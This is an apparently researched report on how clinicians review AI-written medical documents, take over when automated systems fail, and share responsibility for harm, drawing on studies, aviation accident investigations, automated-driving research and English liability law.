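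A nurse can see at once whether a summary is clear and well organised, but has to check the record or ask the surgeon to find out whether it is accurate and current. The tool also replaces abbreviations with plain English, which takes longer to read and sometimes makes a nurse wonder whether the wording matches what the surgeon meant. The results came from a conference talk and covered ratings of the summaries, not what happened to the children.

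Other comparisons suggest that AI summaries are now often as good as doctors' or better:

- *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared the two for 100 hospital stays and found similar quality. The AI versions contained more errors and had a higher average harm score, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 7. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* adds that physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors.
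- Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays in which 12 doctors, who did not know who had written each summary, approved 92% of AI summaries with only minor changes and 70% of clinicians' summaries.
- For 60 long and complicated stays at Stony Brook University, reviewers preferred the AI summary in 95% of cases and found fewer omissions in it, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*.

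The studies used different models and standards, so their results cannot be combined into a single score. But they weaken the case for returning to documents that clinicians write without help. The GP could also have received a handwritten summary with no restart date.

### Whether review catches the errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to test how doctors handle errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors: one misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

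In a study where 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, four drafts contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the physicians, and between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft unchanged. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports.

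The study had no group that answered the same messages without AI. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, so the study shows that review was a weak safeguard but not how many errors the drafts caused. The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. If so, physicians could be more likely to miss the remaining errors of a better AI system.

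*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health, both after editing. Ten trainee doctors each spent ten minutes on a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether the AI or a physician had written it. They changed 31.5% of the average AI summary and 44.8% of the average physician's summary.

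Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing which was which. They judged that the AI versions were more complete but contained more invented or wrong statements. On that second measure, they preferred the physician's version in 26% of comparisons and the AI version in 9.5%, and rated the rest equal. Most of the differences were slight. They attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The order was often wrong because the software was built on models from 2023 and had to work from summaries of summaries. Newer models have more capacity and no longer need to do this.

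Small and colleagues did not count the mistakes before editing, so their results cannot show how many the trainees removed. But they show that a draft that needs less editing can still end up with more errors. A hospital that judged summaries only by how much doctors changed them would have preferred the AI summaries.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, where doctors prepared discharge documents either from a standard template or by editing an AI draft. Of 153 children, 117 completed the trial. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 additions that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the AI had spelled out wrongly.

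The doctor who treated the patient is more likely to notice an unsupported addition than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because the addition is new to them while the expansion looks like tidying. For example, a doctor may write "PE" for "physical examination", and the software may expand it to "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lungs. If the note said "PE normal", the result is "pulmonary embolism normal", which is odd enough to notice. But if it said "PE today, no new findings", the expanded version reads smoothly and could lead a later doctor to think that the patient needs an anticoagulant.

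None of the trial's 117 final records contained an error with serious consequences, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But the trial had only 58 AI-assisted records, so it could easily have missed a rare serious error.

Review can work well on cruder drafts. In research cited by O'Kane and colleagues, review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

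| What reviewers were checking | Share caught or removed |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition notes: clinically significant errors | About 88% |
| AI discharge documents: unsupported additions | 82% |
| AI replies to patients: drafts with planted errors | About 33% |
| AI discharge documents: wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |

These figures come from different tasks and some are based on small numbers, but the pattern is plausible. Speech recognition errors often produce strange sentences, and unsupported additions describe things the doctor doesn't remember. The errors that readers missed were mostly in fluent text, and to notice some of them, the reader had to think of something the draft had not mentioned, such as ketoacidosis.

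Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong AI suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of very experienced readers, while inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones. Reading an X-ray is a different task from checking a note, but hospitals often leave discharge summaries to trainees, who may be the most easily misled by a wrong draft.

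Editing can also remove things that should have stayed. In a Korean study, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and later edited AI drafts for the same patients. JUCM reports that the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for completeness and correctness. But the unedited drafts were the most complete, scoring 4.34 out of 5, against 4.23 after editing. The physicians may have cut material they considered unnecessary. They had also already written up each case, which probably made them better reviewers than a doctor who sees the draft first.

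In ordinary practice, clinicians can also ignore a draft, and for patient messages they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in several live trials used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, though one trial later reached 36%. Rejecting drafts is a form of review that protects patients if the rejected drafts are the dangerous ones, but they may not be. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) predicts that obvious surface flaws will put clinicians off a draft, while they will miss subtle errors of clinical reasoning. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of AI drafts to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

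### Less burnout, little time saved

Clinicians tend to like ambient AI scribes even when the tools save little time. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians used one of two scribes or worked as usual. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference, according to HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025). Scores for burnout and mental workload improved with both. Physicians said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

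Most other studies also report less burnout. In the largest survey that O'Kane and colleagues found, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Much of this evidence comes from comparing clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, with no control group. Clinicians who volunteer for a new tool may also be the most likely to say it helped.

In the Stanford pilot, average exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. Two of the ten physicians who answered the survey had higher burnout scores afterwards, and three had a higher mental workload. More than 65% thought they were saving time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was at most about three minutes and could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the main benefit was not having to start from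 a blank page.

Studies of AI-drafted messages show the same split. One trial in the review by Hu and colleagues found lower workload and exhaustion scores but no change in the time clinicians took to reply. In another, clinicians with AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations found that AI drafts often ran too long and left out follow-up questions. Unneeded drafts also give clinicians more to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that the software at a New York health system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

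The less time clinicians spend checking AI notes, the more time these tools save, but the less safe they are. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI note. A doctor with 20 patients would spend an hour and a half a day on that. A doctor who signs each note after 30 seconds would save 80 of those minutes, which would look like a success in the hospital's time records. The Stanford researchers also warned that hospitals might use any time saved to expect more of clinicians, which could cancel out the relief from burnout. Higher expectations would also leave less time for checking.

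### Remedies

The remedy hospitals have adopted most readily is to link each statement in a draft to its source. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with the software company Epic to add links from each fact in an AI summary to the clinical note it came from. NYU Langone also planned a randomised trial of the tool's effects on note quality and the time notes take, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. MedAgentBrief's summaries also had citations, and physicians found few hallucinations in them. But neither project compared drafts with and without links, so their effect is unknown.

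Links make inventions and inaccuracies quicker to check, if doctors use them. They don't help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. They can also give false reassurance. In Mrs Cole's case, the discharge summary would link "apixaban discontinued" to the ward doctor's signed note, which contains the same statement. The GP would need a link to the recorded conversation, and a hospital that deletes its recordings early can't provide one. Keeping recordings longer reduces privacy, which may make some patients less willing to speak freely.

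Software could also mark the parts of a draft that it has low confidence in. O'Kane and colleagues list this as a possible future feature of ambient scribes, so there is little evidence on whether it works. It seems most promising for speech recognition, where software might highlight a drug name or a "not" that it could have transcribed wrongly. It is less promising for the language model that writes the note, because a model can be wrong with high confidence, as the escalation tests by Zheng and colleagues showed. Highlighting may also lead doctors to skim the rest of the note.

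A third remedy is for clinicians to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends this for diagnosis, but only as a proposal. The veterinary radiologists who had to commit to a judgement first resisted the AI's advice more, but they resisted good advice as well as bad.

For documents, the method could be simpler and have a smaller drawback. Before opening the scribe's draft, the ward doctor could enter the two or three most important decisions, such as "apixaban off, restart in two weeks if blood count steady". The software would then check that each one appears in the note. This targets omissions, because the doctor recalls the conversation before the draft can shape that memory. It would take perhaps 20 seconds per patient. None of the studies of AI notes described here tested this method, and a doctor who forgets the restart date when making the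 list will probably also miss its absence from the draft.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* offers some support for checking summaries against a list of key facts. A panel of AI models judged whether summaries contained the specified facts, and its judgments agreed well with those of physicians. A list lets the checker spot omissions, although somebody still has to decide what belongs on it.

Checking drafts against other records can also help. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* looks up local information before it evaluates a draft reply, which helped it find more errors with fewer false alarms. But the researchers called omissions notoriously hard to address, because a busy clinician has to think of what else might matter beyond the patient's question.

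Hospitals could train reviewers by planting errors in drafts. Biro and colleagues used planted errors to measure performance, and the same exercise could show each doctor which kinds of error they miss. There is no good evidence yet that it would make doctors better at checking real drafts. General teaching about AI does not seem enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. Practice with feedback on their own mistakes might work better. The exercises should use invented patients or a copy of the record, because a planted error that a doctor misses in a live note could reach a patient.

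A hospital can start by keeping the AI's original drafts and comparing a sample of them with the signed versions and the source records, which needs no new technology. Yesil recommends this because counting edits shows only what reviewers changed. If the comparison shows that doctors keep missing wrongly expanded abbreviations, the hospital can stop the software from expanding them. If restart dates keep disappearing, it can add a required field for them whenever a doctor stops a drug, so that the GP sees a blank space instead of a sentence that looks complete.

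## Can a clinician take over when the AI stops or fails?

Taking over from an AI system is harder than checking a note it wrote. The clinician has to do the task themselves, often without warning and after weeks of leaving it to the system. A doctor checking a note has the text in front of them and can usually take a few more minutes over it.

Suppose the software that monitors Mrs Cole's ward freezes at one in the morning. Somebody first has to notice, which is difficult if the screen still shows the last readings. That person then has to work out which patients were getting worse, when the software last checked them and what it had already done. The staff also have to be able to count breathing rates and judge who needs a doctor without a risk score. A takeover can fail at any of these steps, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

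### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why takeovers go wrong concerns industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But the routine work kept operators skilled. Without it, their timing deteriorates and they find it harder to recall what they know about the plant. A formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Takeovers usually happen because something has gone wrong, so the operator also faces a harder problem than the ones they used to solve every day.

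Watching the automation does not keep people ready to take over. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Understanding also takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer in seconds doesn't have that time. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators see so few failures.

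Automation could still make work safer overall, even if staff become worse at handling emergencies. If staff handle 100 emergencies a year and mishandle 5% of them, five people are harmed. If automation cuts the emergencies to ten and staff who are out of practice mishandle 20% of them, two people are harmed, and better preparation might have protected those two as well. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators and did not measure, in any industry, whether having fewer emergencies outweighs handling them worse.

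Some plans for intensive care would give clinicians much the same role as Bainbridge's operators. In the survey by Bienefeld and colleagues, most data scientists favoured fully automated monitoring, with humans as troubleshooters. One data scientist saw little danger in occasional failures, saying "it's not that patients will die from this".

### An autopilot that hid the problem

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later the engine lost power completely.

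The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left instead. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the official US investigation, gives the readings from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel, turned left | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
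| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

The aircraft hardly tilted for over a minute, while the autopilot used up all the correction it had. The crew knew the engine had failed, because the flight engineer had told the captain and was trying to restart it. Sujan and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the pilots learned of the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot.

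The captain was watching the falling airspeed and missed the roll, although the instrument that showed the bank was right next to the airspeed indicator. The earliest sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, but he did not routinely check it and his hands were not on it.

At 10:14:50 he disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, the pilots could not make sense of their instruments and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

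The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The engine fault itself was manageable, since the same engine had lost power on two earlier flights and those crews had restarted it and continued safely.

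A medical device could hide a problem in the same way. Suppose a machine adjusts Mrs Cole's oxygen flow to keep her blood oxygen level steady. The level stays at 94% all evening, while the flow she needs rises from two litres a minute to seven. A nurse who sees only the 94% will think Mrs Cole is stable. When the machine reaches its maximum flow, she could get worse within minutes, and the nurse would have had no warning.

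### A sudden takeover with unreliable data

On Air France Flight 447, the crew noticed the problem at once. The Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, and the captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit while he rested. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed what happened:

1. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, probably after ice crystals blocked the probes. One co-pilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up.
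2. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000 and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend.
3. The speed on the left-hand display became correct again after 29 seconds. But at 2:10:51 a warning began to sound for a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the air meets them at too steep an angle. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot kept raising it.
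4. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped at about the time the captain returned, although the stall had got worse, because the computers rejected the angle measurements when the measured speed was very low. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.
5. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

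A pilot took the controls almost immediately, so this takeover would have counted as a success in a study of reaction times. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. The co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The investigators also criticised the safety assumption that a surprised crew would keep the aircraft steady, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure.

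An earlier alarm might have prevented the dive on Flight 006, but it would have done little to help a crew that did not respond to a stall warning for 54 seconds.

### How long drivers need

Researchers can study takeovers experimentally with automated cars. The software drives until it meets a situation it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over, who by then may be doing something else. Sujan and colleagues describe a study in which 49 experienced drivers were told about the limits of a partly automated car, then used it for a week in simulated or real commuting conditions. By the end, most had stopped watching the road and spent about 80% of the time on their phones or reading.

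*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while those given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, perhaps because they saw no reason to hurry.

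Takeovers were faster in urgent situations, when the request used sound or vibration, and when drivers had already done one in the same experiment. Drivers holding a phone or another device were slower. Average takeover times can also obscure the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulations in which drivers needed from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

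In these experiments, researchers usually stopped timing when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses the driver's first deliberate action as the endpoint, typically turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A driver can do either without knowing what the surrounding traffic is doing.

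Studies that kept measuring after drivers took over found a much slower recovery. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers who resumed control in a simulator at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*. The car would have travelled more than a kilometre in that time. The review also describes an earlier experiment in which drivers responded to the signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving, because they were less aware of the situation.

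Researchers often allow distracted drivers seven seconds between a request to take over and the hazard. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with poor situation awareness. In the studies they compared, drivers first acted after an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended limits allowed another six seconds after that. With a much longer limit, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

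*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads. The car must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing down and stopping. The manoeuvre can normally begin no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

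Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed for these systems to 130 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022). A car at that speed covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. The rule gives the car a fallback if the driver is asleep, but it can't ensure that a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds understands the situation.

### Insulin systems that hand back control

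Some people with diabetes already take over from software at home. In a hybrid closed-loop insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts the background insulin from a pump. The system is called hybrid because the user still has to enter meals. When the software cannot continue, the user takes over, or a parent does if the user is a child.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which gained US approval in 2016, was the first of these systems on the market. It left automatic mode if glucose stayed high for too long, if the pump had been delivering its maximum or minimum dose for hours, or if sensor readings were missing or unreliable. In some cases it first delivered insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes. It then returned to background rates that the user and clinic had set in advance, so the user still received insulin if nobody responded.

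The rule about hours at the maximum dose addresses the same problem that occurred on Flight 006. A pump at its limit cannot correct any further, and the user needs to know that before glucose gets out of control.

But the 670G took a lot of work to use. *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 young people who started using it. Within six months, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using automatic mode. Their reasons included having to calibrate the sensor, the number of alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. A companion study, *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (2020), found that time in automatic mode fell from about 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth.

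Newer devices need less help. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed 780G System*, Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022) report that 4,120 users of a later Medtronic model spent 94% of the time in automatic mode. The data came from the manufacturer and from people who had uploaded their readings, so they may overstate how well the device works for users in general. Insulet's Omnipod 5 has a limited mode that keeps delivering background insulin when sensor readings stop.

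Fewer interruptions are good for users but give them less practice. A family that starts with one of the newer systems may rarely have to manage high glucose by hand, but will still need to know how when the sensor fails. The share of time in automatic mode does not measure this skill. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, the family can get a separate reading that they can trust, using a finger-prick test.

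### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

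Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021 and then used it for only some colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
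|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes around the end of 2021 could have contributed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed.

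The figure for examinations with AI gives some support to these objections. Even with the software's help, endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it was introduced. That could mean there were fewer adenomas to find or less time to look for them. But a real loss of skill, only partly offset by the software, would produce the same pattern.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change of habit seems more likely, such as waiting for the software's marker instead of searching the whole screen. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time for polyp detection and eye gaze* (2022), an eye-tracking experiment, found that people moved their eyes less when they watched colonoscopy videos with detection software. A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just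 as bad for the patient whichever is the cause.

Randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it, would give a firmer answer. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

Trainees could be worse affected, because the Polish endoscopists had already learned to find adenomas without AI. Sujan and colleagues asked whether radiographers would lose expertise if they saw only the images that an AI system selected for them. They also pointed out that developers often train AI on human readings. If people get worse at reading images, the training data for the next system may get worse too.

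### Where cockpits and cars stop being a guide

Pilots and drivers usually see within seconds whether a correction has worked, but in medicine the result may take days. If software has been setting an antibiotic dose too low since Monday, the first sign may be a patient who deteriorates on Thursday. The doctor who takes over then has to treat that patient and review the software's decisions for every other patient. The consequences of a missed adenoma may not appear for years.

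A pilot also takes over only one aircraft, usually with a colleague in the next seat, while a night doctor may be covering 60 patients. If the software that monitors all of them stops and the doctor spends five minutes on each, the last patient waits nearly five hours. Sujan and colleagues raised a related problem for wards where one clinician works with several AI devices at once. Updates that are useful from one device may be too much from ten.

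Many medical AI tools can stop without putting anyone in immediate danger, since a doctor can type a note and a radiologist can read X-rays in the order they arrive. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap. But a pump that maintains an intensive care patient's blood pressure has to keep working while somebody finds the fault, like an aircraft in flight. For failures that leave only seconds to respond, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the process.

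A hospital therefore can't apply a seven-second limit from research on cars, but it can measure separately how long staff take to respond and how long they take to understand what is wrong.

### Practice, drills and displays

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A hospital could similarly schedule sessions without AI, but the patients in those sessions would lose any benefit the AI brings.

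The Polish figures also raise doubts about this remedy. After the software arrived, endoscopists still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If they did lose skill, repetition alone did not prevent it. One reason may be that nobody tells endoscopists at the time that they have missed an adenoma. Practising on recorded examinations with known findings would provide that feedback without putting patients at risk.

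People need simulation to practise for rare failures, but both flights show that it can leave out the skills they later need. The captain of Flight 006 had dealt with engine failures in 11 simulator sessions during his initial training on the aircraft, but the airline's simulator programme did not include recovering from an extreme bank or dive. The co-pilots of Flight 447 had not practised recovering from a stall at high altitude.

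The University of York's *Handling change during operation* recommends simulations away from patients and dry runs where care takes place. A ward could rehearse a night without its monitoring software while a second team watches the real system and steps in if a patient gets worse. Staff would find out whether they have enough paper charts and who decides which patients to see first. An announced drill tests the plan but not how staff react to an unexpected failure, and surprise overwhelmed the crew of Flight 447. Making the real software fail more often would be a poor substitute because, as Bainbridge warned, staff would stop trusting it.

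People can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge favoured teaching general strategies over fixed responses. On a ward, that might mean checking the sickest patients first, using a measurement that does not depend on the failed system, and only then trying to work out what went wrong.

A continuous status display would help most with hidden problems like the one on Flight 006. Mrs Cole's oxygen machine could show the flow beside her blood oxygen level. It would also need an alarm for when the flow approached its maximum, because people stop watching a display that hardly ever changes. For the frozen monitoring software, the most useful thing to display would be the time of its last reading.

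A crashed program can't report its own failure, so a separate device has to check that it is still running. Bainbridge also recommended wiring the most important readings directly to their displays so that they would stay visible if the computer failed. A ward could keep bedside monitors that work without the network, and print an hourly list of each patient's latest readings and any tasks the software had started. If the screen froze, the nurse could then use information at most an hour old to decide whom to check first.

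## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed after a handover?

Suppose the software that monitors Mrs Cole underestimates her risk. At two in the morning, a nurse tells the night doctor that Mrs Cole looks more breathless. Busy with another patient, the doctor opens Mrs Cole's record on the nearest computer and sees that the software rates her risk as low. The doctor agrees, notes that she can wait until the morning round, and carries on. At six, the nurse finds her unconscious. She survives with permanent brain damage.

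The hospital investigates and finds that the software had used an oxygen flow of four litres a minute, recorded at eight the previous evening. By two she was on seven litres. The hospital had never connected the ward's new oxygen meters to the software, so nurses typed in the readings when they had time. The company warns in its manual that the score is unreliable if the oxygen reading is more than four hours old, but the screen doesn't show the reading's age, and nobody had told the doctors about the warning.

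### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Question | In Mrs Cole's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | Who had to do something for her that night? | The night doctor, and the nurse if the doctor did not come |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | Depends on what each person controlled and knew |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay compensation? | Depends on the country's law and what her lawyers can prove |
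| Institutional accountability | Who has to explain the failure and prevent the next one? | The hospital and the software company |

The duty to act exists before any harm occurs. The doctor's duty to assess Mrs Cole began when the nurse called, whatever the software showed. The nurse still had to watch her, and to call someone more senior if she got worse.

Moral responsibility for an action depends on controlling it and sufficiently understanding it and its likely consequences. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes these two conditions, which philosophers trace back to Aristotle. Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. The night doctor controlled the decision to wait, and could have walked to bed 12. The doctor did not know that the oxygen reading was six hours old, but did know that a nurse was worried, which is a good reason to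 look at the patient. The company's designers controlled the screen and the hospital's managers controlled the meters, though none of them knew anything about Mrs Cole.

Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody fully meets both conditions when an AI system makes the decision. They want assessments of blame to include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians.

Legal liability can fall on someone who did nothing morally wrong. An English hospital has to pay compensation for a doctor's negligence even if its managers acted properly. The hospital also remains accountable as an institution whatever a court decides, because the next patient faces the same danger if it disciplines the doctor but leaves the meters unconnected.

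### Blame at the end of the chain

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

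Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply this idea to medical law. A heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, and they fear that clinicians will similarly draw liability away from AI systems whose design clinicians cannot influence. They point to Tesla collisions in which Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. A driver can't do anything useful in that time, but would probably still be liable in a country such as the UK, where liability depends on fault. Lawton, who declared a competing interest as "a potential liability sink", heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford.

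Under English law, the doctor is the easiest person to sue. Mrs Cole's lawyers could argue that a reasonable doctor would have examined her, which needs less evidence than a claim against anyone further removed from her care. If they succeed, the hospital pays because it employs the doctor, a rule called vicarious liability. This gives the patient a defendant with money, but it usually depends on finding the individual clinician negligent.

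A claim against the software company is harder. Her lawyers would have to identify a defect in the software and prove that it caused the injury, which could require expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also predates modern software. Lawton and colleagues write that software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Act, and that a court judges defects as of the time of supply, so the Act does not cover later updates. The doctor could ask the company to contribute to the damages, but would face the same problems of proof, and the company may have excluded such claims in its contract.

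Mrs Cole has a better alternative than many patients would, because she could sue the hospital directly for failing to connect the meters or train its staff. But her case is unusually clear. If the only problem had been that a model gave too little weight to her breathing rate, she might not be able to identify a similar failure by the hospital.

Clinicians can suffer psychologically as well as financially when a patient is harmed. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and that learning from the incident helps some of them to recover. A doctor can learn little from an error that nobody can explain, though they might decide to stop using the software.

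### Check everything or trust it

The standard answer to these worries is that the AI only advises and the clinician decides. Habli and colleagues argue that this leaves clinicians with two bad choices. Clinicians can form their own opinion of every case, so that the AI adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly and have even less control and understanding of what they are doing.

Their example is AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 items from the record and gives new advice for every four-hour period. The record does not contain fluid lost through the skin and lungs, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A doctor can catch that error at the bedside. But the doctor cannot see how the system weighed the 48 items, and would have to work out the treatment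 from scratch to check this.

The dilemma is weaker when a clinician can check one crucial fact instead of the whole calculation. Checking Mrs Cole's oxygen meter would have exposed the mistake in a few seconds. But the clinician has to know which fact to check, which is why the missing age on the screen matters so much.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may face a claim for delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. The paper argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who are already short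 of time and attention.

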